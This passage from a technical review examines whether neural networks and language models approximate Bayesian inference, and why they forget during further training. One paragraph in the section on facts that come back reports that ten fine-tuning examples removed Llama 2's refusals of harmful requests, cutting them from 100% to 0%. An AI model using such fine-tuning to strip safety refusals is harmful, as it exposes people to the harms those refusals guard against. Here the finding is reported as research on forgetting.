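The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found a famous case of the first error. Their participants read a description of a man called Jack and judged how likely he was to be an engineer. One group was told that he came from a set of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, the other from a set of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds in the two groups should differ by a factor of (7/3)², or 5.4. The average answers were 0.55 and 0.50, so the odds differed by a factor of only 1.2.

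Dasgupta and colleagues propose that the brain contains a recognition model, a learned mapping from questions to posterior probabilities. Because its capacity is limited, it becomes accurate for common questions and learns to neglect the kinds of information that have seldom mattered.

In the simulations in Dasgupta's dissertation, *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines* (2019), a small network received the prior, the contents of two urns and a sample of balls, and output the probability that the sample came from each urn. With two hidden units, it gave almost the same answer whenever the exact log-odds were above 5 (a probability of about 99.3%), so it under-reacted to strong evidence, as people do. With eight hidden units, it came close to the exact posterior. When 90% of the small network's training questions had uninformative samples, its log-odds stayed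 roughly between −1 and 1 (probabilities of 27% to 73%), however strong the evidence was.

The group then tested 201 people. On each trial, a wheel of fortune with known odds selected one of two urns, and participants saw a ball drawn from it and judged which urn it came from. For the first 80 trials, one group had lopsided wheels and nearly balanced urns, so the prior was more informative than the ball. The other group had the reverse. Both groups then did the same kinds of test trial. The researchers fitted this formula to the answers:

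log posterior odds = α_P × log prior odds + α_L × log likelihood ratio

Exact Bayesian inference has both coefficients equal to one.

| Earlier experience | People, α_P | People, α_L | Network, α_P | Network, α_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative priors | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Informative evidence | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

People shifted in the predicted direction but much less than the simulated network did. The experiment is evidence that experience changes how people weigh the two sources, but it is weaker evidence for a recognition model, because participants might simply have learned whether to look at the wheel or the urns.

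### Recovering a posterior from a series of predictions

The main reply to the argument about lost information is that a network's predictions for every possible continuation of its data can together determine a posterior. A sequence is exchangeable if its probability does not depend on the order of the observations. By de Finetti's theorem, if this holds for sequences of every length, the predictions must be those of a Bayesian mixture in which the observations are independent under each hypothesis. A forecaster whose predictions meet this condition therefore has an implicit prior and posterior, even without storing either.

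Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, turn a related theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob into a practical method. They regard uncertainty about a parameter as uncertainty about data that nobody has seen yet, since an endless run of tosses would reveal a coin's bias exactly. Their procedure, called predictive resampling, generates the missing data from the forecasts:

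1. Start with the observed data and draw the next observation at random from the current forecast.
2. Add it to the data, update the forecast, and draw again, many times over.
3. Calculate the quantity of interest, such as the proportion of heads, from the completed sequence.
4. Repeat the whole simulation many times and record how the results vary.

After one head from the box of three coins, the exact mixture forecasts heads with probability 0.713. In long simulations, the proportion of heads settles near 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, in 6.7%, 33.3% and 60% of simulations respectively. These percentages are the posterior weights of the three coins, even though the simulations used only forecasts.

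The method requires coherent forecasts. Simulated observations add no real information, so they should not change the forecast on average. After one head, the forecast probability of heads is 0.713. A simulated head raises it to 0.799 and a simulated tail lowers it to 0.5, so the average after the next toss is 0.713 × 0.799 + 0.287 × 0.5 = 0.713. A sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value is a martingale, so Fong and colleagues call the resulting distribution a martingale posterior. With exact Bayesian forecasts, it is the ordinary posterior. The martingale condition is weaker than exchangeability, so the method also works with some forecasting rules that do not come from any prior.

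Aswadi and colleagues applied predictive resampling to small transformers. One had trained on coins whose bias was equally likely to be anything from zero to one. Simulations that started with no data recovered a nearly uniform prior, and those that started with 5 heads and 27 tails closely matched the exact posterior, which has a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.06. They then repeated earlier experiments with limited numbers of training tasks, using urns, linear regression and Markov chains. As the number of tasks grew, the implicit posteriors showed the same shift from memorising tasks to generalising that Raventós's group had found in average predictions.

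### Coherence tests on language models

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, checked whether language models meet the martingale condition. They gave each model 50 outcomes from a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and repeatedly had it generate 25 or 100 more. If the forecasts are coherent, the average outcome should not drift as the generated sequence gets longer. The researchers compared the drift with the range expected from an exact Bayesian model under the same sampling procedure. In a second check, they used the correlations between generated outcomes.

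When the models generated 25 tosses, most stayed within the expected range, though GPT-4 was the main exception. When they generated 100, they fell outside it more often. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed when given 100 numbers from a bell curve and asked to generate 50 more. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

As Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 received more real tosses, the spread of their simulated results shrank more slowly than Bayesian inference requires. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had few tosses. For Mistral and the largest GPT-3, the spread shrank at closer to the Bayesian rate.

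Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian, though they acknowledge that long simulations are a demanding test. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from the correct procedure at each step, the chance of at least one departure is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. A model can therefore have a very small amortisation gap on each forecast and still produce simulations that drift. This fits the explanation from Genewein's group, but it doesn't make the posterior recoverable in practice, because recovering it requires long simulations.

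The test also assumes that order carries no information. This is true of the data, but the model's prior need not assume it, since order matters in many text sequences. Consider a source that repeats its last symbol 90% of the time. After a head, the probability of heads is 0.9 on the next toss but only 0.82 on the one after. A coherent Bayesian who gave such sources enough weight in their prior would violate the martingale condition. The results therefore rule out exact Bayesian inference with an exchangeable prior, but not every kind of Bayesian inference. They also come from models several generations older than today's.

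Non-exchangeable training data can't explain such failures in PFNs, because PFNs train on tables whose rows are exchangeable. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (Fortini, Petrone and colleagues, 2026) reports that TabPFN, a widely used PFN for tables, failed both the martingale condition and a weaker version of it in earlier tests. Tests of a still weaker version were inconclusive. The paper's own small transformer, trained only on coin flips, passed checks of a condition weaker than all of these. So far, the clearest evidence of a recoverable posterior comes from small networks on very simple tasks.

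### Estimating the uncertainty behind a PFN's forecast

Users of PFNs often want to know how much of a forecast's uncertainty more data could remove (epistemic uncertainty) and how much is inherent in the source (aleatoric uncertainty). Nagler and Rügamer (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* that a PFN's output mixes the two, and that users cannot separate them from a single forecast. The example of the two forecasters who both give heads a 50% chance shows why.

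Nagler and Rügamer take one forecast from the PFN and then update it with a separate statistical rule that is guaranteed to satisfy the martingale condition. They avoid running long simulations with the PFN itself because its forecasts may be incoherent and the computation grows with the cube of the simulation's length. With TabPFN, their 90% intervals for an upper quantile contained the reference value 79% to 99% of the time across eight real datasets. Intervals from bootstrapping, which refits the PFN to resampled data, did so 57% to 90% of the time. The reference was another PFN forecast, based on the larger held-out part of each dataset, so the test cannot detect errors that both forecasts share.

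This method gives useful intervals, but the posterior comes only partly from the PFN. The PFN sets the centre, while the width depends heavily on the added rule's learning rate. In the paper's simulations, a different rate made the intervals far too narrow.

*TabMGP* (2025), by Ng, Fong and colleagues, calls TabPFN again for each simulated observation, which is much slower. On 22 quantities estimated from a wine dataset, its intervals were narrower than those of a conventional Bayesian analysis and had higher coverage rates, 81% to 100% against 63% to 78%. Good coverage does not require exact coherence, so this result is compatible with TabPFN's failures on the martingale tests.

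Fortini and colleagues avoid simulation altogether by measuring how much the forecast moved as the real data arrived. Let gₖ be the forecast after k tosses and Δₖ the change caused by the k-th toss. After n tosses, they approximate the posterior over the coin's bias by a bell curve with mean gₙ and variance Vₙ/n, where

Vₙ = (1/n) Σ k² Δₖ²

For a coin of completely unknown bias, the kth toss changes the exact forecast by the forecast error (the outcome minus the forecast) divided by k + 2. Multiplying the squared change by k² roughly cancels this division, so Vₙ is close to the average squared error and Vₙ/n is close to the exact posterior variance. A forecaster who is certain that the coin is fair never changes the forecast, so the variance is zero.

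The calculation needs only one pass through the network for each observation. It was tested with TabPFN on survey data from 753 people, and its uncertainty bands for employment by family income were similar to those from a standard Bayesian regression. However, it is a large-sample approximation, and its single bell curve cannot represent a posterior with two separate peaks.

### Posteriors inside the network

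A network's internal state may keep distinctions that averaging removes from its output. For the box of three coins, the exact forecast for heads is 0.5 both before any tosses and after one head and one tail. If the next toss lands heads, the forecast should rise to 0.713 in the first case but only to 0.634 in the second. A recurrent network has to distinguish the two cases in its memory to get both forecasts right, much as Mikulik's and Ortega's groups found in networks that track counts. A transformer has less need to store this distinction because it can read the earlier tosses again.

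Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, found that small transformers trained only to predict the next symbol from a hidden Markov model still represent the posterior over its hidden states. They calculated the exact posterior after each sequence. With three hidden states, each posterior is a point in a triangle, and for one hidden Markov model the possible points form a fractal. A linear map from the network's internal activity reproduced this fractal.

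They also studied a source in which different posteriors lead to the same next-symbol forecast. The final layer alone did not show the full set of posteriors, but activity from all layers together did. This is direct evidence that information missing from the output can survive inside the network.

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), by some of the same researchers, argues that attention performs a restricted, parallel version of Bayesian updating, which later layers refine. Both papers use sources with a few known hidden states. The researchers could fit the linear map only because they knew the exact posteriors, which they would not know for a language model trained on ordinary text. A successful fit also shows only that the information is present in the network's internal activity. To show that the network uses it, researchers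 must change that activity and check whether the forecasts change as Bayes' rule predicts.

### Making the inference step explicit

*Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (Mittal, Elmoznino et al., 2024) tested whether forcing a network to compute something like a posterior gives better results. An ordinary transformer processes the examples and the new question together, so it can answer by comparing them directly. In the modified version, one part compresses the examples alone into a short vector, which acts as a bottleneck, and another part predicts the answer from that vector and the question. In linear regression, the ideal vector would contain the unknown coefficients.

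The two designs performed about equally well, and the bottleneck did not generally help on unfamiliar inputs. The vector captured the hidden variables of the task, but the part that turned them into predictions was the weak point. Replacing that part with the correct formula improved performance on unfamiliar inputs.

An explicit bottleneck makes the inferred quantities easier to read, but it improves predictions only if the network also uses those quantities correctly. An explicit mixture meets this condition automatically, because each hypothesis comes with its own rule for making predictions. The bottleneck also doesn't require full posterior inference, since the network could pass a single best guess at the coefficients through it without representing how uncertain that guess is.

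## Forgetting during further training and over long inputs

A network can also lose information it once held, either because further training changes the weights that produced its old answers or because a long input contains more evidence than its memory can hold. Bayes' rule by itself causes neither loss, because each observation multiplies every hypothesis's unnormalised probability by a likelihood, and no later observation removes that factor.

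### The same tosses in two orders

Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 200 times and gets 100 heads and 100 tails. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the bias estimates (100 + 1)/(200 + 2) = 0.5, whatever the order of the tosses. Now take a learner that stores a single number p, starts it at 0.5, and changes it after each toss by

p ← p + 0.1(x − p)

where x is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. This is SGD on half the squared error, with a fixed step size of 0.1. If all the heads come first, p rises almost to 1 and then falls to 0.00003. If all the tails come first, it ends at 0.99997. Each update multiplies the influence of every earlier toss by 0.9, so after 100 more tosses an old one has less than a thirty-thousandth of its original influence.

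A different step size removes the effect. With a step of 1/n at the n-th toss, p is the average of the results, which is 0.5 in any order. With a step of 1/(n + 2), p is exactly the Bayesian estimate. Shuffling the tosses also helps, because the fixed step then typically leaves p within about 0.1 of the right answer.

Shared weights also matter when a network learns more than one thing. If a learner keeps separate numbers for a red coin and a blue coin, tosses of the blue coin cannot change its estimate for the red one. But if the red estimate is s + r and the blue estimate is s + b, both depend on the shared weight s. An SGD step on a blue toss moves s and b by the same amount, so when blue tosses raise the blue estimate by 0.4, they also raise the red estimate by 0.2. The update rule, the shared weights and the unshuffled data together cause forgetting in networks.

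The estimate of 0.5 is right only if one coin produced all 200 tosses, because old evidence should lose influence when the source changes. For a run of 100 heads followed by 100 tails, the data are about 10⁵⁷ times as probable if someone swapped the coin at the midpoint. A mixture that allows for swaps would give heads a probability of about 0.01 on the next toss, much closer to the SGD learner's estimate than to 0.5.

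Even then, the mixture keeps the first coin's record. If it also allows a 1% chance before each toss that someone swaps the first coin back, two heads in a row would raise its forecast above 0.95. The SGD learner's forecast would reach only 0.19, because it has to learn the first coin again from scratch.

### Carrying a posterior over the weights forward

The 1/(n + 2) step works because n records how much evidence already supports the estimate. A network would need such a record for all its weights together, which is a posterior over the weights. If θ stands for the weights, and two datasets D₁ and D₂ are independent given θ, then

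log p(θ | D₁, D₂) = log p(D₂ | θ) + log p(θ | D₁) + constant

The old posterior serves as the new prior, so a learner that stored it exactly could discard the earlier data, D₁. Nobody can store it exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers in continual learning, who train networks on a sequence of tasks, replace it with a simpler approximation.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps the best weights for the old task, θ*, and an importance Fᵢ for each one. Training on the new task then minimises

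−log p(D₂ | θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with a stiffer spring for a more important weight. The importances come from a diagonal approximation of the Fisher information, as Zhu, Hao and Kuruoğlu (2025), in *Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference via Gaussian Mixture Approximation*, explain. Fisher information measures how sharply the old data pin down a weight, and "diagonal" means that the approximation treats each weight separately.

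EWC's quadratic penalty approximates the old evidence well only near the old estimate. For example, suppose a coin lands heads in 50 of 100 tosses, so θ* is 0.5 and F is 400. If the next 100 tosses contain 70 heads, EWC with λ = 1 gives an estimate of 0.602, close to the exact estimate of 0.600 from all 200 tosses. If the next 100 tosses are all heads, EWC gives 0.81, while the exact estimate is 0.75.

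The diagonal approximation causes a further error. In the two-coin example, tosses of the red coin constrain only the sum s + r. Under an exact posterior, s could rise freely as long as r fell by the same amount, but EWC penalises both changes.

Variational continual learning (VCL) keeps a distribution over the weights instead, usually an independent bell curve for each one. For task t it finds the distribution qₜ that minimises

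KL(qₜ ‖ qₜ₋₁) − E[log p(Dₜ | θ)]

The first term penalises qₜ for departing from the previous distribution, and the second rewards fit to the new data, averaged over weights drawn from qₜ. If qₜ could take any shape, optimising these terms would give the exact posterior.

#### Sampling did not prevent forgetting

VCL with one shared output layer barely improves on plain SGD when each task is telling two handwritten digits apart. In *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023) tested whether VCL's use of bell curves caused this. They sampled weights by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a gradient-based form of MCMC that researchers treat as the most accurate method for Bayesian neural networks. After each task, they fitted a mixture of bell curves to the samples and used it as the prior for the next task.

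Their test had five tasks, each of which required separating two classes of points in a plane. The network had two layers with ten hidden units. Running HMC on all five tasks at once gave 100% accuracy, so there were weights that worked for all of them. When HMC was run on one task after another, the network still forgot earlier tasks and did no better than with VCL and a shared output layer.

Kessler and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the fitted density. Samples drawn from it performed as well as the HMC samples on the current task, but the fit had removed probability from regions of weight space needed for the next task. Particle filters fail in the same way when they drop a hypothesis that later data would favour. Because the experiment didn't carry an exact posterior forward, it doesn't show that doing so would lead to forgetting.

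Exact inference can still perform badly if the model is wrong. In a second example, Kessler and colleagues estimated one unknown mean from 110 observations around −1 followed by 110 around +1. The exact posterior settled near 0, which fits neither task. With 20 observations from the first task and 200 from the second, the estimate ended near 0.8. They call this forgetting, but the posterior has lost no evidence and would be the same whatever order the data arrived in. The model assumes a single mean for both tasks, whereas a mixture with two means could fit both.

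Storing some old data often works better than carrying a prior forward. Kessler and colleagues' alternative represents each class by a bell curve in the output space of an ordinary network, updates those curves exactly, and keeps 200 old examples per task to train the network. After learning the ten digits two at a time, it told all ten apart with 94% accuracy, compared with 33% for VCL and 53% for VCL with stored examples. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, methods that used old examples to approximate the old likelihoods also had higher final average accuracy than methods that used the last approximate posterior as a prior.

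#### A step size for every weight

Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, return to the idea behind the 1/n step. Their method, metaplasticity from synaptic uncertainty, gives each weight a mean μ and a variance σ², and changes the mean by

Δμ = −σ² × gradient + (σ²/(Nσ₀²)) × (μ₀ − μ)

where μ₀ and σ₀² are the mean and variance of the original prior. The variance acts as the step size, so weights that the data have pinned down move slowly and uncertain ones move fast. The second term pulls each weight gently back towards its prior, which makes the network forget on purpose. The target is the posterior given only about the last N batches of data.

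Without this term, the variances would shrink towards zero and the network would eventually stop learning, a failure called catastrophic remembering. The coin estimate has the same problem, because after 10,000 tosses its step size is 0.0001. If the coin were then swapped for one with a different bias, each new toss would hardly change the estimate.

Bonnet and colleagues trained a network to recognise five families of animals, with a new species from each family in every task. After three tasks, it still had 93% accuracy on the first task, compared with 72% for an ordinary network trained by SGD. It was also more accurate on species it had not seen, at 74% compared with 65%. Choosing N still requires guessing how quickly the world changes, as does choosing the switching rate in Fixed Share.

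### When SGD resembles a Bayesian update

SGD, which these methods treat as the problem, itself comes close to Bayes' rule under special conditions. *Continual learning with the neural tangent ensemble* (Benjamin, Pehle and Daruwalla, 2024) starts from the fact that a posterior over fixed predictors does not depend on the order of the data. It then shows that a network whose weights have moved only slightly from a starting point is approximately a mixture of fixed predictors, one for each weight.

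If weight i has moved by Δwᵢ and the absolute movements add up to z, its predictor, or "expert", is

p(y | x, expert i) = p(y | x, W₀) × (1 + z sign(Δwᵢ) ∂ log p(y | x, W₀)/∂wᵢ)

and its share of the mixture is |Δwᵢ|/z. Each expert makes the starting network's prediction, tilted in the direction in which that one weight has moved. Applying Bayes' rule to the shares after a new example gives an update that is nearly SGD on one example at a time. The differences are that each weight's step is proportional to how far it has already moved, and that the total movement stays at z.

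This would make forgetting impossible as long as the experts stay fixed. They stay fixed only in the lazy regime, an idealised limit of very wide networks whose gradients do not change during training. In real networks the gradients change, so the shares end up describing experts that have since changed. Benjamin and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and found that the experts changed less in wider ones. But when they kept using the gradients from the start of training, learning broke down once the real gradients had drifted away from them. In this account, deep networks forget because they learn new internal features, which is also what makes them useful.

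### Erased abilities or a skewed choice of task

When a language model does worse on old tasks after fine-tuning, it may have lost the ability to do them. Or training may have changed which task the model infers from a prompt, so that the usual prompt no longer elicits an ability the model still has.

The box of three coins shows how to tell these apart. Suppose a network has learned to match the exact mixture, and someone fine-tunes it on the 0.9 coin alone. If fine-tuning only skews the implicit prior, say to 0.999 for the 0.9 coin and 0.0005 for each of the others, the network will first forecast about 0.9 for heads, but four tails in a row will make the 0.1 coin the most probable. If fine-tuning has erased the 0.1 coin, the forecast for heads will not fall to 0.1 however many tails the network sees.

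Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed the skewed-inference explanation in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*. Their main evidence is that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so any capability it restores must still have been in them. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) cite the same evidence in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*.

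*Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) supports this explanation. A function vector is a pattern of internal activity that represents a task, such as giving the antonym of a word. After instruction-tuning a model on a series of tasks, the researchers added an old task's original vector back into the model, and its performance on that task improved. The vector helps the model select the task but would be of little use if the model had lost the ability to perform it.

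#### Facts that come back

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on biographies of 20,000 new people. Its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of this further training.

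To test whether the model had lost the old facts, they retrained it briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when they did this after those 150 steps, and to 96% when they did it at the end of training on the new people. The two halves contained different facts, so the retraining could not have supplied the answers. It must have restored the model's ability to use facts still in its weights.

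They saw a similar reversal in safety training. Ten examples designed to make Llama 2 completely obedient reduced its refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence about memory, because refusing is a simple behaviour that a model might relearn from scratch with ten examples.

Palit and colleagues found that a transformer can partly recover forgotten facts without retraining on any old material. They split the possible answers to each question, such as the list of cities, into two halves. People in group A had answers from the first half, and people in group B had answers from the second. After the transformer had learned both groups, they trained it only on new people whose answers came from the second half. Its recall of facts about group A collapsed, partly recovered as training continued, and then slowly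 declined.

Their explanation is that the network's internal states for questions about hometowns share a component, because the questions look alike. Every new answer comes from the second half of the list, so early updates all push this component towards that half. This shifts the old states in the same direction, and the network comes to favour second-half answers over group A's, even though the differences between individual facts have barely changed.

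A normalisation layer, which rescales each state to a fixed length, then reverses the shift. Because the length is fixed, a larger common component leaves a smaller component to identify each fact. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, this harms them too, so further training shrinks the common component and the old facts reappear. The old facts never reappeared in a simplified model without normalisation. Subtracting the average shift from the transformer's outputs removed the collapse and left only the slow decline, which comes from changes specific to each fact.

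The researchers repeated the test on OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on ordinary text. Recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered when the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities. It did not recover when the new facts were the manufacturers of real products, perhaps because a product's type helps predict the type of manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful. In both cases, removing the largest direction from each weight matrix's update restored recall of most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size restored none.

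Both explanations of forgetting are therefore partly right. Much of the early loss occurs because the model can no longer access knowledge it still has, which can happen within a few hundred training steps. The slower loss that follows erases individual facts. Measuring accuracy at only one point in training cannot distinguish the two kinds of loss.

#### Losses that a simple correction cannot undo

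If the skew were just a fixed preference for some tokens, a fixed correction to the model's outputs would undo it. Yang (2026), in *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, tested this on 14 pairs of models, each a base model and a version with further training. The correction added a constant bonus or penalty for each of the 4,096 most common tokens, with or without a temperature that makes all forecasts more or less confident.

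On ordinary web text, the token corrections alone recovered at most 10% of the lost predictive accuracy, and adding a temperature raised the maximum to 36%. Models trained further on mathematics had lost the most, 0.49 and 0.80 nats per token, and the corrections recovered about 1% of that loss. Even the 36% is hard to interpret, because in a simulation the same correction recovered 29% of the loss from random damage. The corrections were the same for every prompt, so these results rule out only a skew that affects every prompt in the same way. A skewed choice of task would affect different prompts differently.

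Harmon (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted the questions that models answered correctly before further training and wrongly afterwards, since gains on other questions can offset these losses in an average. Reinforcement learning or supervised training of base models caused low to moderate forgetting overall, and moderate to large gains in mathematics and logic.

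### Spare capacity and rehearsal

A network without enough capacity for new information must lose some old information to store it. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, cite estimates that a transformer can store two to four bits per weight, which is at most three megabytes for a model of six million weights. They trained models of this size on English and then on Spanish. A model trained on 20 tokens of text per weight could learn Spanish without getting worse at English, but one trained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other.

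When a model had spare capacity, rehearsal prevented nearly all forgetting, even without stored data. A language model can generate samples that resemble its training data, so Marek and colleagues sampled text from the original model and, during fine-tuning, penalised the KL divergence between the original and new models' predictions on that text. A small model trained on addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn lost its earlier skills without rehearsal and kept them all with it.

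The method also worked when Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was fine-tuned to write code in a hardware description language. Given only the start-of-text marker, the model produced passages resembling its pretraining data, and rehearsing these almost eliminated the decline in performance on science and general-knowledge questions. Smaller training steps also reduced forgetting, as the coin example would suggest, but required proportionally more steps, whereas rehearsal allowed large steps with little forgetting.

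In Bayesian terms, rehearsal replaces a stored posterior with new samples from something close to the old training prior. It protects the abilities that those samples cover. An ability that appears in one sample in a million gets almost no protection, just as the network learned little about the two-headed coin because it was so rare in training.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce supplied answers. In on-policy reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers and training makes the successful ones more probable. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two on mathematics, science questions and tool use with a three-billion-weight model, and on a robot task with a larger one. At equal performance on the new task, RL preserved old abilities much better than SFT.

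Suppose a base model answers a question with A 40% of the time, B 10% and C 50%, and both A and B are correct. Keeping only the correct answers and rescaling gives 80% A and 20% B. This is Bayes' rule with the base model as the prior and a likelihood of one for correct answers and zero for wrong ones. The resulting posterior has a KL divergence of 1 bit from the base model. A model trained on a teacher that always answers B would be just as accurate, but its divergence would be 3.3 bits.

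Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the rescaled distribution is the closest to the base model of all distributions that are always correct, and that RL converges to such a solution under certain conditions. One condition, which a neural network may not satisfy, is that blending any two distributions the model can produce gives another that it can produce.

They also found that divergence from the base model, measured only on the new task, predicted how much of the old tasks a model had forgotten. In a small image-classification experiment, this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the weight changes explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%. The best predictor was the divergence in the opposite direction from the one in the proof, so the theory does not fully match the measurement. But when the researchers used SFT to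 teach the small network the correct labels closest to its original predictions, it forgot even less than with RL. This is good evidence that forgetting depends on the distribution a model learns rather than on the algorithm.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage for RL in Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion weights. Many RL methods include an explicit penalty for moving away from the base model. As Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, sets out, the ideal result of such training has the form of a posterior,

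π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(y | x)/β)

with the base model π₀ as the prior, the reward r in place of the log likelihood, and β as the strength of the penalty. This penalty looks like an obvious explanation, but removing it made little difference in most of Chen and colleagues' experiments. Shenfeld's group did not use one at all.

Both groups conclude that the important factor is training on the model's own current answers. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with bell curves. If the model is a single curve, moving it to a new task loses slightly more of the old task with RL's objective than with SFT's. If the model has two curves, one for old knowledge and one close to the new task, RL's objective moves the second and leaves the first almost unchanged, whereas SFT's also takes probability from the first. A language model with many abilities is arguably more like the two-curve model.

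Chen and colleagues found that training on a fixed set of the original model's correct answers caused more forgetting than RL. This fits the theory badly, because such training should lead to exactly the rescaled distribution in the example. Collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data substantially reduced the forgetting. A likely reason for the extra forgetting is that repeated training on the same finite set of answers takes the model past the distribution they came from.

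Later studies mostly agree that a model forgets less when it trains on its own answers. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found less forgetting when a model learned from feedback on its current answers than when it imitated a fixed set of answers that its initial version had produced as teacher. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reduced forgetting by having the latest model answer old prompts again and training it on the answers that scored well. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple mathematical model that supervised fine-tuning on entirely correct answers can still cause forgetting, because the network also fits the teacher's style, which shifts the boundary between right and wrong answers.

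### Forgetting within one input

When a network is in use, its weights stay fixed, so a prompt cannot overwrite what training stored. But the network can still lose evidence from the prompt. A transformer can access earlier tokens only within its context window, the maximum length of input it handles at once. A recurrent network has no such limit but must compress all earlier input into a fixed-size memory state.

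A predictor that uses only the last 100 tosses of a coin forgets all earlier ones. After 100 heads and then 100 tails, its window contains no heads, so it estimates the probability of heads as 1/102, or about 0.01, even if it applies Bayes' rule perfectly to those tosses. The window also causes a permanent loss when the coin's bias is stable. An estimate from 100 tosses loses about 0.007 bits per toss compared with knowing the bias, or some 7,000 bits over a million tosses. The exact posterior predictive loses only about 10 bits in total, because its estimate keeps improving.

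A fixed-size state can keep all the information a problem requires if the data has a short summary. The number of heads in a million tosses fits in 20 bits, which is why small recurrent networks can match the exact answer for coins. Other problems have no short summary. If an input lists 10,000 names, each with a random six-digit number, a network needs about 200,000 bits to be able to give the number for any name. If its state holds only 100,000 bits, it cannot answer correctly for much more than half the names, however well it has been trained. An explicit posterior would need the same 200,000 bits, so its only advantage is that its storage can grow with the data.

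A transformer may not give evidence its proper weight even when the evidence fits in the context window. Fan points out that the order of the examples in a prompt can change a transformer's predictions even when the order carries no information. The network may also not have learned to update correctly on inputs longer than those in training.

Discounting old tokens is correct when the source changes, as it did in the tests by Genewein's group, but it underuses relevant evidence when the source stays the same. A user who knows that the early part of a long input still matters can paste it in again near the end. Users have no such remedy for facts that further training has erased from the weights.

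## Failure on inputs unlike the training data

Training does not constrain a network's output on inputs absent from the training data, such as inputs longer than any it was trained on. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* stresses that the network's output on such inputs may differ from the exact answer by any amount.

How much this failure matters depends on whether exact Bayesian inference would do well on the same inputs. The answer differs for rare inputs, inputs outside the support, and misspecification.

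A rare input is one that the training prior can produce but seldom does. The exact posterior is as reliable on a rare input as on a common one, so any extra error comes from the network.

An input outside the support is one that the training loop never produces, such as an eleventh toss when the training sequences have ten. The exact mixture over coins still gives an answer for an eleventh toss. It would give none if the coin landed on its edge, because every hypothesis assigns that result zero probability and Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero.

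Exact Bayesian inference can also fail under misspecification, when no hypothesis describes the real source. The inputs may still look ordinary. The coins in the box can produce any sequence that a coin with a 70% chance of heads can produce, so a network could match the exact mixture on every such sequence and still have the mixture's long-run loss of about 0.12 bits per toss.

### Twenty heads, then twenty tails

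In this example, the box holds three equally common coins, which land heads with probability 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the training sequences are 41 tosses long. One sequence begins with twenty heads followed by twenty tails. After the heads, the exact mixture gives almost all its weight to the 0.9 coin and only 8 in a million to the fair coin. Eight tails are then enough to give the fair coin the largest weight. After all twenty tails, the two biased coins together have a weight of about 3 in a billion, and the forecast probability of heads is 0.5.

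This opening has a probability of ⅓ × 0.5⁴⁰, or about 3 in 10¹³. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained each network on 64 million sequences, and a training run of that size would have about a 1 in 50,000 chance of including it.

A network can give the right forecast after an opening that is rare in training. Every other opening with twenty heads and twenty tails is just as rare, but 4% of the training sequences start with one of them, and training rewards a forecast of 0.5 after each. A network that only counts heads and tails is in the same state after any of these openings, so it also gives the right forecast after the one with two long runs.

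Another network might count in the same way but, after twenty identical tosses in a row, ignore all earlier tosses. After twenty heads followed by twenty tails, it forecasts heads with probability 0.1. Ignoring the earlier tosses has almost no effect on the training loss. If one of the biased coins produced the run, the earlier tosses almost always favour the same coin, so ignoring them hardly changes the forecast. It matters only for the fair coin, whose last twenty tosses are all the same about twice in a million times. The excess loss is therefore at most 0.00001 bits per sequence, out of a total of about 28. Because the two networks have almost the same loss, the inductive bias determines which one SGD finds.

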